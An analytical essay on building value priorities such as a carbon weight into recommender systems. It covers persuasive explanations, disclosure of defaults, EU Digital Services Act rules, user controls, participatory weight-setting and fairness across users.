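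The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each item. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which saw different explanations for the two greener items.

| Explanation | What it told people about a certified hotel | Share choosing a greener item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Its facilities match what you asked for | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | "It is also recommended for its Green Key certification" | 54% |
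| Framing | The certificate means the hotel "actively reduces environmental harm" | 69% |
| Social norm | "Many guests booking in this area" chose it for its certificate | 67% |

Framing means presenting a fact in a way that emphasises one side of it. For example, shoppers prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat". A descriptive social norm tells people what others do in the same situation.

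Half the items were greener, so people choosing at random would have picked one about 50 percent of the time. The baseline of 51 percent therefore shows no general preference for greener items. The share was three points higher with plain disclosure, which could easily be chance. But each group had only about 130 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval is compatible with a share from roughly 41 to 65 percent, so plain disclosure may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect.

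The evidence that wording matters is stronger, because framing and the social norm both did significantly better than plain disclosure in a direct comparison. The results were similar for coffee and hotels and held after the researchers controlled for how much each participant cared about nature.

People's ratings of how much the explanations helped them choose did not predict their choices. Plain disclosure and framing each raised this rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A company that tested its explanations only with a survey might conclude that plain disclosure worked as well as persuasion. Ratings of how easy the decision was followed the choices more closely. They rose by 0.84 points with framing and 0.40 points with the social norm, but did not rise significantly with plain disclosure.

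The researchers also put a green badge on the two greener items in all three groups that read about sustainability, because text alone had much weaker effects in a pilot test. The 69 percent therefore reflects both the framing and the badge, and a site that changed only its wording should expect a lower figure. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had to pay more for the greener item.

Plain information does sometimes change what people choose. In the Dutch food experiment, Nutri-Score labels alone led people to choose healthier products. Those labels graded every product, so shoppers could see which were worse as well as which were better. In the hotel study, the researchers told the language model to name the certificate "without evaluative language and without explaining it". A guest who had never heard of Green Key would have learned little from the name. Framing may have worked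 partly because it told people what the certificate was for. The researchers could have tested this by giving a fifth group a neutral explanation, such as "Green Key is an environmental certificate that an independent body awards to hotels."

The study also did not test three of the four disclosures, because its explanations left out how much weight sustainability had in the recommendations, how it affected an item's position and where the data came from.

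### Does persuasive wording inform people?

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller argue that their explanations preserve autonomy because they change only the text about each option. Users still see the same four items and can pick any of them. The sustainability claims are based on a verified attribute, and people who read the persuasive versions were as satisfied with their choices as everyone else. All four items also met the user's stated wishes equally well, so nobody had to give up a feature they wanted, such as a pool, to get a certified hotel.

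This defence is stronger than any a site could give for moving the beef lasagne to page ten. But respecting autonomy also requires not misleading people, and both kinds of persuasive wording have problems in that respect.

The social-norm explanations made claims about other customers without any data. The researchers asked the model for "a concrete behavioral observation about what similar guests actually did", but gave it only the user's preferences and the hotel's attributes. It had no booking data to support a claim such as "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel". The researchers checked the explanations for accuracy and found that 99.2 percent were supported, but they checked the claims about sustainability, not those about other guests. A real booking site that used this wording without evidence would be deceiving its customers. If the site did check its bookings,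 it might find that few guests had considered the certificate, and telling customers this could put them off.

The framed explanations started from a true fact but made it sound as important as possible. According to one, a certified hotel was "helping preserve the planet for generations to come". The same words would fit a hotel whether it had cut its emissions by half or by 2 percent. The prompt asked only for the positive consequence of the attribute and limited the explanation to 50 words, so praising the benefit left less room to state its size or the source of the claim.

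Even the plain explanation gave a doubtful reason for the recommendation. People read that the site recommended the hotel partly for its certificate, but the recommender scored hotels only on the user's preferences. It then picked two certified and two uncertified hotels, so a certificate gave a hotel no advantage. This did no harm in an experiment, but a shop could just as easily display a well-written reason that has little to do with its ranking. The researchers mention the general criticism that an explanation written afterwards may not reflect how the system made the recommendation.

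It's also unclear whether the persuasive versions made people think more carefully. The researchers designed them to encourage reflection, but think decisions became easier because the wording gave people a shortcut for choosing between equally good options. A shortcut does little harm when four coffees are equally suitable and have no prices. In a shop where the greener coffee costs a pound more, it could lead someone to stop comparing too early.

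A site can reduce these problems by keeping the facts separate from the persuasion. For example, it could show the footprint, its source and its effect on the item's position in a fixed line under every product, regardless of the text above it. It could then ask a sample of shoppers what they had learned, such as whether carbon had affected the order and how much they would save by switching. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller asked people whether the explanations were clear, and the average rating was above six out of seven in every group. These ratings don't show how much people learned, since someone can find an explanation clear and learn almost nothing from it.

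The researchers think a site that uses such explanations needs to be open about its intention to persuade, but they did not test whether the wording would still work if the site disclosed that intention. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which participants were told about defaults.

### Do defaults still work when people know about them?

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". If so, a provider would have to choose between being honest and being effective. In a 2011 report, a House of Lords committee judged direct disclosure ethically better, but thought it enough if a perceptive person could notice the nudge, partly because fuller openness might weaken it.

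In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers. The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.

Each participant was randomly given a form with answers already ticked in favour of either treatments that prolong life or a focus on comfort. Some learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

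The researchers averaged the answers for five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Among people who did not yet know about the defaults, 46.9 percent chose comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2 percent when prolonging life was the default, a gap of 17 points. Among those who had read the warning, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 percent, a gap of 10 points. The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it. People who learned about the default only after the first form still showed a gap of 11 points on the second form, which was blank.

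The warning raised the share of people who chose comfort by 11 points among those whose default favoured prolonging life, but by only 4 points among those whose default favoured comfort. More than three-quarters of participants had named comfort as their overall goal, so the warning may have helped mainly those whose default went against what they wanted, although chance could explain part of the difference. If the pattern is real, providers should welcome it, because disclosure helps people who disagree with a default to depart from it without changing what the others choose.

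In experiments on planning medical care, Chew (2023) found that people who learned of a default that conflicted with their own preference became more interested in finding out how to record that preference. The effect seemed to work through reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose.

Participants in Loewenstein's study knew that chance had decided which boxes were ticked, so they had no reason to treat the default as advice. A grocer would instead give a reason for the default, such as "We preselected plant-based mince because it has a lower footprint." Some customers would take this as a recommendation and others as pressure. Loewenstein and colleagues conjecture that defaults would hold up even better if people learned that policymakers had chosen them as the best option.

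Later experiments mostly support the view that disclosure does little to weaken defaults. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, nudges changed behaviour slightly more when a message disclosed them, by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

This small advantage may not be real. Two standard corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared in the studies that allowed both disclosed and undisclosed nudges to be compared with no nudge. Some of the messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which is a reason to comply that has little to do with openness.

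For environmental choices, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.07. This is fairly good evidence that disclosure has little effect on green defaults, at least in laboratory and online experiments. Only two of the 117 results came from the field, both about food, and disclosure made almost no difference in those either. Disclosing a default also seems to have little effect on how people feel about the supplier, since Bruns and colleagues found no clear effect on how participants viewed the nudge or its source.

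These findings are hard to apply to persuasive explanations because about 88 percent of the results concern defaults. The analysis had only nine results on behaviour for nudges that change how people receive information, such as framing and social norms. Their average was −0.06, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.06, so disclosure might make no difference or might weaken such wording somewhat. Someone who reads "Many guests chose this hotel", followed by "We are telling you this to influence your choice", may well discount the first sentence. A preselected tariff, by contrast, still saves people effort after they know about it.

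If a default still affects people's choices once they know about it, its effect doesn't depend on concealment, which partly answers the objection that defaults are manipulative. But people who knowingly keep a default may not agree with it, since they can know about its influence without knowing how to correct for it.

The effect of telling users also depends on what the message contains. Bruns and colleagues note that "transparency" can refer to the existence of a nudge, its aim, the psychological mechanism behind it or the organisation responsible. The Swiss electricity supplier's letter, with its price comparison in a postscript, would count as transparent by some of these definitions, even though many customers may not have read that far.

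### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act is the European Union's main rule on explaining recommendations. According to the text from the Council of the EU, an online platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options users have to change the parameters.

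Under Article 27, a marketplace that gave carbon a large role in its recommendations would have to say so and explain why. It would not have to disclose the weight, how carbon affected a particular product's ranking, or where the footprint figure came from. Because the rule covers only the most significant criteria, a platform might also leave out a priority with a small weight. The platform can make the required disclosures in its terms and conditions, where a shopper comparing products is unlikely to look.

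Article 27 covers all online platforms, not just the very large ones (Verfassungsblog, 2023), but it probably doesn't cover a retailer's own shop. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at the request of its users and makes it available to the public. This includes a marketplace where outside sellers list their products, but not a supermarket that writes its own listings and sells its own stock. Customer reviews are information from users, but they probably don't make the shop a platform, because the definition excludes features that are minor and purely ancillary to another service. On this reading, Article 27 also doesn't cover an electricity supplier that preselects a green tariff. The law may therefore not require an explanation in two of the clearest cases of a built-in priority.

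A marketplace also has duties to its sellers, who lose business if a carbon priority ranks their products lower. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a separate EU regulation on platforms and businesses already protects business users by requiring disclosures about ranking.

Article 25 of the Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, so an invented claim about other guests would more likely fall under consumer law. None of these articles deals with whether a footprint is accurate or a hotel is really "preserving the planet". A separate law, Directive 2024/825, covers environmental claims.

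Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as her tastes.

A platform can rank products by carbon footprint without profiling anyone, so a shopper who chooses the option without profiling may still see a list that favours low-carbon products. Carbon could count for more than before if the marketplace dropped the personalised relevance score and kept the carbon score. A health priority that relies on a user's medical conditions is different, because the platform would have to stop using that information in the ranking.

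## Who should set the weight, and can users change it?

A shop can tell its customers that carbon affects the ranking and still decide alone how much weight carbon gets. Each customer could instead set the weight, or sellers, residents and others affected by the ranking could help set it. These approaches often overlap, because a provider that lets users change the weight still has to choose the default.

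### Leaving it to the provider

Someone has to set a weight before the first user arrives, and the provider knows the most about what each weight will do. It has data on prices, environmental footprints and purchases, and it can test several settings. It also has a reason to choose well, because it loses customers if the results are poor. In Google Maps, for example, Google sets the limit on extra travel time, so drivers get a sensible route without studying fuel economy. Drivers would find it hard to choose a good limit themselves because the saving on one trip is so small.

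But the provider also has a financial interest in how λ is set. A grocer that earns more on plant-based mince than on beef has a reason to set λ high even if it doesn't care about emissions, and one that earns more on beef has a reason to keep λ near zero. Customers can't tell from the list which motive determined λ.

Commercial interest also affects which changes a company launches. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, expect that a social media company that adopted value-based ranking would combine it with its engagement measures, and they acknowledge that platforms often let engagement dominate the final decision. A value then gets only as much weight as the company can give it at little cost. That may still be enough to be useful, since the Berkeley study of Amazon products found large cuts in estimated carbon with at most a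 5 percent loss of ranking quality. But users and the people harmed by emissions have no say in whether the limit is 5 percent or 15.

### Giving users a switch or a slider

If users choose the weight, it can reflect aims and circumstances that the provider doesn't know about, and users can refuse a priority they don't share. The simplest control is an on/off switch, like the one for fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps. A switch is easy to understand, but a driver who would accept two extra minutes but not five must either accept the provider's limit or have the system ignore fuel use. Switching a priority off also doesn't give users a neutral list, because the provider designed the underlying ranking too.

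A slider for λ lets users choose settings in between. In the lasagne example, the order changes only at λ ≈ 0.22, 0.54 and 0.84, so moving the slider from 0.25 to 0.5 would change nothing. But with two of the three models in the Berkeley study, a shopper could move an evenly spaced slider most of the way without harming her list, then ruin it with the last small movement to the top.

The shop can avoid this by spacing the slider's positions according to their effects. It could offer five stops, each lowering the list's average footprint by a similar amount, and end the slider before irrelevant products start to rise. It could also label the stops in familiar units. For example, a driver can answer "How many extra minutes would you accept to save fuel?" much more easily than choose between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3.

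### Choosing among named values

A provider can also offer a slider for each of several values, so that users decide which values count and how much. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that does this for X, formerly Twitter. They began with 145 values from six published lists, including a classic psychological survey, a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about, and the list that Stray and colleagues drew up for recommender systems. They removed values that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and values that depend heavily on personal taste. They then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78.

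The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's feed. For each value the user has picked, a language model rates each post 0 (absent), 1 (weakly present) or 2 (strongly present). The user gives each value a weight from 0.1 to 1, either for or against. The extension multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. If a user weights "Wisdom" at +0.5 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" at −1, a post rated 2 for wisdom and 1 for spam scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. It ranks below a post rated 1 for wisdom and 0 for spam, which scores 0.5. The formula has no relevance term, because X has already selected the posts for engagement.

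User controls work only as well as the model's ratings of which values a post expresses. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model with human raters on 12 of the values, and the two agreed about 81 percent of the time on whether a value was present. The model was usually closer to the average human rating than a single human rater was, so some of the disagreement arises because people read the same post differently.

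The researchers first interviewed 12 people, who tried one of the six original lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, though practice with the first list may have contributed to that preference. In a larger experiment, the researchers gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the original lists, and let everyone adjust their feeds for ten minutes. Those with the library set weights for about half of the 78 values on average.

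Some values got less weight when people had more values to choose from. The average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people with a shorter list and 0.07 among people with the library. Kolluri and colleagues think people with the library turned to more specific values, such as "Broadminded" or "Care, compassion, empathy". People may also have spread their attention over more sliders. Either way, whoever writes the list influences the weights that users choose. The experiment recorded which values people picked, but not whether they would have kept using the feeds they made.

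### Can people see the values they asked for?

A control is of little use if people can't tell that it did what they wanted. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell, using 19 values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while opposite values, such as caring for others and personal achievement, tend to conflict. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the system combined the scores using weights from −1 to 1.

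In the first experiment, 141 US users of X answered a 57-item questionnaire about what mattered to them. They then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, both drawn from their own accounts. One feed kept the platform's order, and the system ranked the other by one of the person's top four values. Participants had to say which feed had more content reflecting that value. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves before trying to identify the resulting feed. Depending on their group, they could move one to five sliders or all 19.

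| How the system got the weights | Feeds correctly identified |
|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% |
| One slider, set by the user | 72.6% |
| More than one slider, set by the user | 61.5% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, participants actually recognised the feed they had asked for about 52 percent of the time with a questionnaire value, 45 percent with one slider and 23 percent with several. On that assumption, people who combined several values usually couldn't see the effect.

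Most of the fall came when people went from one value slider to more than one, and further sliders made little difference. This pattern needs another test because the researchers compared one slider with several only after seeing the results. They had planned to look for a steady decline with each added slider, and found no significant trend.

Some values were much easier to recognise than others. In the first experiment, people identified 90 percent of the feeds ranked by caring and 90 percent of those ranked by preservation of nature, but only 47 percent of those ranked by avoiding upsetting others. The nature figure comes from just ten cases, with a confidence interval of 60 to 100 percent. It is some evidence that people would notice a green priority in a feed, where posts about nature look different from other posts. They might not notice one in a shop, where a low-carbon kettle may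 look just like any other.

People can recognise a feed without preferring it, and the researchers did not ask which feed people would rather use. The order people created with all 19 sliders had almost no correlation with the platform's order, but this is too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. Their formula ignored the platform's ranking except to break ties, so almost any weights would have produced an order unrelated to it.

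The study doesn't point to an ideal number of sliders. Some people who could move only a few found it hard to leave out values they cared about, while some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed. Average ratings of effort did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Telling the system in plain language

Users can easily express conditions in words that they can't express with sliders, such as wanting lower-carbon dinners on weekdays and anything on Saturdays. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Meta added a prompt for such requests to "Your Algorithm", a set of Facebook controls. Users can also add or remove topics on the list of interests that Facebook has inferred about them. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. When users tap "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also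 ask what they liked or disliked about it.

The two buttons are older than the prompt. They began as "Show more" and "Show less", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed* explained at the time that "Show more" raised a post's ranking score only temporarily. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that an interest the user adds through the newer topic controls also gets extra weight for a limited period.

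"Your Algorithm" lets people change the topics they see, but not the goal of the ranking. Facebook combines their instructions with existing signals such as viewing and engagement. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that Meta's announcement gave no formula for weighting the stated preferences. A user can ask for fewer disaster videos, but Meta has not described any setting that would make time spent watching count for less. Someone who watches too much of everything therefore can't fix the problem by listing topics. Meta offers some firmer controls elsewhere, such as the option on its *User Control* page to snooze suggested posts for 30 days.

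Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, asks in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* what should happen when an instruction conflicts with the user's later behaviour. He imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps recommending articles about the illness. Suppose the reader asks for no more of these recommendations and later opens one article about it. If the recommender treats the instruction as just another signal, the click may start to cancel it.

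What users ask for sometimes conflicts with how they behave. Meta's engineers reported in 2022 that some users liked a post and then asked to see less of that kind of content. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" could still adapt to behaviour, provided users know that it will. Trattner also wants platforms to explain how they interpreted a request and what they will show instead.

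One reason to let the instruction override the user's behaviour is that she gave it to correct what the system had learned from that behaviour. If more of the same behaviour can overrule it, she can't make the correction. But people also change their minds without updating their settings. Someone who asked a grocery site to hide meat during a month of vegetarian eating may have forgotten the request a year later and wonder why the site never suggests chicken. The site could keep the setting and occasionally ask whether she still wants it, instead of quietly dropping it after a few clicks.

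### How many people use the controls?

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have changed their topics on Facebook or Instagram. The trade publication Social Media Today speculates that Meta is counting on few people doing so, because recommendations drive the growth in engagement on its apps and widespread changes could reduce it. In Meta (2022), the company's engineers wrote that they had fewer data points from "Show more" and "Show less" than from likes and other interactions, which supply billions. This is slight, indirect evidence, and the number of taps doesn't reveal what share of users made them.

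Stray and colleagues report more broadly that most users leave recommender controls alone. This finding is probably a better guide than experiments, which can give a misleading picture. Participants in the Alexandria experiment re-ranked their feeds almost seven times in ten minutes, but the researchers were paying them to try the controls. Most people in the screen-time experiment set limits for themselves after researchers offered them a tool to do it. People may willingly use a control that is in front of them but never look for it in a menu.

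People may also reasonably ignore a new button if earlier ones disappointed them. One person Kolluri and colleagues interviewed had used a platform's "Not interested" option, but soon saw the same topics again.

If only 5 percent of a grocery site's customers ever move its carbon slider, the other 95 percent get the λ the site chose. The slider matters to the 5 percent, who may include the people who object most, but the site can't cite the slider as evidence that everyone else agrees with the weight. As Trattner says about social media, better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

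### Deciding together

User control also falls short when a priority serves people other than the user. A shopper who sets the carbon weight to zero avoids some inconvenience, but the people harmed by the emissions cannot change her setting. A public or participatory process can give them a say, along with the farmers and manufacturers who lose sales when their products rank lower.

A government could set a value for avoiding a tonne of emissions and require each provider to apply that value to its own products. Fixing the weight λ itself by law would be a poor approach, because its effect varies so much between catalogues.

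In co-design, the people a system affects help design it, instead of commenting once it is finished. The best-known example for an algorithm that ranks options is *WeBuildAI* (2019), in which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. The charity had to weigh efficiency, such as short drives for volunteers, against equity, such as sending food where need was greatest.

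Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped build models of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation came in, every model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings by vote. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the process improved both perceived fairness and the distribution of food. But the community was small and shared a mission. A supermarket with millions of customers would have to work with a sample of them, and some of its suppliers would be competing for the same shelf space.

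Participants will disagree, and the rule for combining their views can decide the outcome. Suppose five people on a grocery site's panel want carbon weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The vegetable lasagne overtakes the beef one at λ ≈ 0.22, so using the mean weight (0.3) ranks the vegetable lasagne higher, while using the median (0.2) ranks the beef one higher.

| Rule | Result | First on the list |
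|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five weights | λ = 0.3 | Vegetable lasagne |
| Median of the five weights | λ = 0.2 | Beef lasagne |
| Points for each person's ranking (2 for first, 1 for second, 0 for last) | Beef 7, vegetable 6, porridge 2 | Beef lasagne |

The mean reflects how strongly the fifth person feels, but people can shift it by exaggerating. The person who wants 0.2 could lower it from 0.3 to 0.26 by claiming to want 0. The median is harder to manipulate because it would stay at 0.2 even if the fifth person asked for 1.0 instead of 0.9. But it would also stay at 0.2 if the fifth person had wanted 0.3, so it may not reflect the views of a minority with a great deal at stake. The points method, a version of which *WeBuildAI* used, doesn't produce a weight. It is useful when people can rank actual dishes but don't know what λ they want.

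An average can also hide disagreement. In the Alexandria experiment, only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight that clearly differed from zero among people with the full library. Yet nearly a third of these people set a weight on even the least used value. Some averages may therefore be near zero because positive and negative weights cancelled out, although small averages are also hard to distinguish from chance with 44 participants. If half a panel wants λ = 0 and the other half wants 0.6, a compromise of 0.3 gives nobody the weight they want. For a value that mainly concerns the user, such as health, there is little reason to impose that compromise when each person could have their own weight.

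Panel members also need to know what a weight does before they vote on it. They can learn this from multistakeholder evaluation, which measures a recommender's results separately for each group it affects. For each proposed λ, the grocery site could report how well the list fits shoppers' tastes, how much small suppliers sell, how much estimated emissions fall and how the shop's profits change. A single average could look good even if a family-run cheesemaker lost half its orders.

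The provider can influence all of this because it usually decides whom to invite, which options to offer them and whether to follow their advice. A retailer that offers its panel only weights between 0 and 0.1 has made the main decision before anyone votes. In *WeBuildAI*, participants gave the charity's staff the largest share of the vote. That was reasonable for an organisation whose purpose they shared, but the same deference to a supermarket would let the company make the decision.

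A company could reduce this problem by having an outside body recruit the panel and choose the options, and by committing in advance to publicly explain any departure from the panel's decision. But if the panel chose a weight that drove customers to a rival with no carbon priority, the company would lose money and emissions might not fall. The decision would then need to apply to the whole industry, which is a reason to prefer legislation for priorities that cost providers a lot.

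Someone must also decide which values users can choose from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that Alexandria could become a marketplace where communities propose values and users subscribe to them. They leave open whether a committee should review each proposal or whether anyone should be able to add a value that breaks no rules. A committee could reject a misleading "healthy" score written by a snack company, but it could also reject values its members don't share.

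### Sharing the decision

Some designs divide the decision between provider, user and public. The simplest is to ask users when they first use the system. When people install Alexandria, it shows them five values, chosen to be as varied as possible, and they can rank each one up or down, or leave it unranked. It then recommends ten more that resemble their choices. A navigation app could ask new drivers how many extra minutes they would accept to save fuel, with no answer preselected.

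Asking users at the start reaches people who would never open a settings menu, but the opening question can influence their answers. "Knowledge, Informativeness", one of the five values Alexandria shows first, was also the most used value in its library, and 89 percent of participants set a weight on it. It may simply be popular, though Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the opening choices may affect what people explore. The provider still needs a default for anyone who skips the question.

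A recommender could also learn a separate weight for each user from her choices. Suppose a shopper who usually buys beef lasagne accepts the vegetable one, which has 0.2 less relevance and 0.7 less carbon. Under the weighted sum, that choice implies a λ of at least 0.22. If she then turns down a lentil soup with 0.5 less relevance than the beef lasagne and the same carbon saving, her λ is below about 0.42. After several such choices, the shop could estimate her weight fairly closely without asking her.

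The estimate can show how much she cares about emissions only if she knew the dishes' carbon footprints. She might have picked the vegetable lasagne because it was cheaper or came first. Recipe ratings on Food.com had little relation to carbon footprints, so a system that learned weights from those ratings would probably give almost everyone a λ near zero, including cooks who want to eat more sustainably. Asking people general questions about their values is not a full substitute either. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared people's questionnaire answers with the sliders they set, the average correlation was 0.39. A learned weight is therefore best used as a suggestion that the user can see and correct, and a weight she sets herself should override it.

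A provider can also set a minimum weight that users can exceed but not go below. This makes sense only for values that protect other people, since a minimum weight on health would override users' judgment about their own good. The higher the minimum, the less freedom users have. With a minimum of 0.1 on carbon, a shopper who wants beef still sees the beef lasagne first, and carbon affects the order only of dishes that suit him almost equally well. If the minimum is 0.3, no setting available to him puts the beef lasagne first.

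To set such limits on social media, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people change how often a value appears in their feeds, but only within a certain range of what the whole population sees. A grocery site could adapt this by setting its minimum carbon weight at the 10th percentile of its customers' weights. But if 95 percent of customers have never touched the slider, the 10th percentile is the site's default, so nobody could go below the number the company picked, even though the rule is meant to reflect customers' views. To avoid this, the site would have to ask a random sample of customers what weight they want and calculate the minimum from their answers.

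## Does the same default treat all users fairly?

A grocery site ranks products with the same weight, λ, for every customer who leaves the settings alone. That weight may do no harm to one customer but move every product that another can eat off the first page. An average over all customers doesn't show this difference.

Researchers noticed this problem early in systems that promote diversity. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, re-ranked film recommendations for about 1,000 people to get more of the catalogue into somebody's top five. With one model, the share of films that at least one person saw rose from 1.6 to 60.5 percent. But some people kept most of their original top five while others lost most of it. Inequality, measured on a scale where 0 means that everyone kept the same share, rose from 0.2 to 20.1 percent. *Modeling User Exploration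 Saturation* (2026) similarly reports that pushing all users equally hard towards unfamiliar items is worse for some of them than for others.

### Three definitions of fairness

User-side fairness concerns how the benefits and harms of recommendations are distributed among users. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of a job site that shows women worse results than men. Three definitions of user-side fairness matter most for a built-in value priority.

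Equal loss requires every user to lose the same amount of relevance, compared with the list they would have seen without the priority. Equal benefit requires the final lists to serve everyone equally well. According to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), equal benefit is the most common definition of user fairness. Protecting the worst-off means choosing the ranking that best serves the users with the poorest results, even if others lose more.

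These definitions can conflict. Suppose a shop can choose between three rankings that cut emissions by the same amount. Without any priority, the list's relevance score is 0.9 for a shopper with many suitable products and 0.5 for a shopper with few.

| Definition the ranking satisfies | Shopper with many suitable products | Shopper with few |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Equal benefit | 0.45 | 0.45 |
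| Protecting the worst-off | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Equal loss reduces relevance by 0.1 for each shopper and leaves the original gap between them. Equal benefit closes the gap, but both shoppers would be better off with the ranking that protects the worst-off. That ranking reduces total relevance no more than equal loss does, but the whole loss falls on the shopper with many options, who could object that the other shopper's dinner also causes emissions.

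The best definition of fairness depends partly on whom the priority is meant to benefit. A carbon priority mainly benefits people other than the user, so fairness concerns how users share the loss of relevance, and equal loss is a natural starting point. A health priority should benefit the user. If it improves the diets only of people who already eat well, it fails the test of equal benefit, even if nobody loses any relevance.

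*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) proposes another standard, in which the quality of a user's recommendations matches how much that user's data helped to train the model. That may be a reasonable way to reward people for sharing data, but it is a poor way to distribute the burden of a carbon priority, because people who shop rarely would bear more of it even though they have no greater responsibility for reducing emissions than people who shop every day.

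Ekstrand (2022) argues in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* that the definition of fairness should come from the particular problem, not from a standard list. Ekstrand usually starts from comparable quality of service, which can require different recommendations for different people because the best items for one person may be wrong for another.

### Two shoppers with the same scores

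Even equal loss is hard to apply, because it requires a common unit. In this example, A is the beef lasagne and B the vegetable lasagne from earlier, and C is a tomato soup with the same low carbon score as the baby porridge. Ana is buying a weekday dinner, and Ben is ordering for a party. The dollar figures are the most each would pay.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A, B and C | $10, $9, $5 | $50, $42, $10 |
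| Relevance after scaling from 0 to 1 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0.8, 0 |
| Loss of scaled relevance if B replaces A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss in dollars | $1 | $8 |
| Loss as a share of the best item's value | 10% | 16% |

The scaling sets each person's least valued item to 0 and the most valued to 1. B is worth $4 more than C to Ana, out of a range of $5, and $32 more to Ben, out of a range of $40, so its scaled value is 0.8 for both. The recommender therefore treats them identically. With λ = 0.3, B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.43 for both, so B moves to the top of each list. If each takes the first item, Ana loses $1 and Ben loses $8.

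The site has treated Ana and Ben equally when losses are measured in scaled relevance, but Ben has lost eight times as much in dollars. Leonhardt and colleagues would compare the share of relevance each person keeps, which is 90 percent for Ana and 84 percent for Ben. Their inequality measure, the Gini coefficient, adds up the differences between every pair of users' shares and divides by a multiple of the total. Here it is about 0.017. If the site scaled the scores first, both users would keep 80 percent and the coefficient would be 0. It would also be 0 if everybody lost half their relevance, so a low value shows that losses are spread evenly but not that they are small.

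The same dollar loss can also matter more to one user than to another. Ben may be willing to pay more because the party matters to him or because he is rich. If he is rich, losing $8 might bother him less than losing $1 bothers Ana. A site designed to minimise dollar losses would then protect its wealthiest customers first. If only one of the two had to switch, that site would choose Ana. A site designed to protect the person who gets less from its recommendations would instead choose Ben, because he would still get $42 of value, compared with her $10.

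Calculation alone cannot settle whether the same default treats all users fairly, because the answer also depends on a judgement about whose losses matter more. But a provider can still avoid assuming that equal scores mean equal losses.

### People with few suitable substitutes

Ana and Ben both have a reasonable alternative to beef. Other people don't, and a recommender may not know it.

Money is the most obvious reason. If the vegetable lasagne costs $2 more, a customer with a fixed food budget has to give up something else to buy it. Time and equipment also matter. Dried beans are cheap but useless to someone without a working cooker.

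A disability can rule out a substitute that looks equivalent in the data. Someone who can't stand for long or grip a knife may depend on ready meals, so a recipe for lentil ragù can't replace a beef ragù that only needs heating. Similarly, a wheelchair user can't take the greener train route a travel app suggests if the station has no lift.

Medical diets cause a different error. Suppose a shopper has to avoid fibre after bowel surgery. The recommender predicts a relevance of 0.8 for the vegetable lasagne because people with similar shopping histories liked it, but its true relevance to her is close to zero. Every time the site moves the dish to the top, she has to scroll past it.

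Food culture affects which swaps people can accept. Pork usually has a much smaller carbon footprint than beef, but a swap from beef to pork is useless to a Muslim or Jewish shopper who avoids pork. A chicken dish may work instead. The default doesn't always burden minorities, though. A family that cooks dal most nights already has low-carbon food at the top of its list, so a carbon weight changes its recommendations little.

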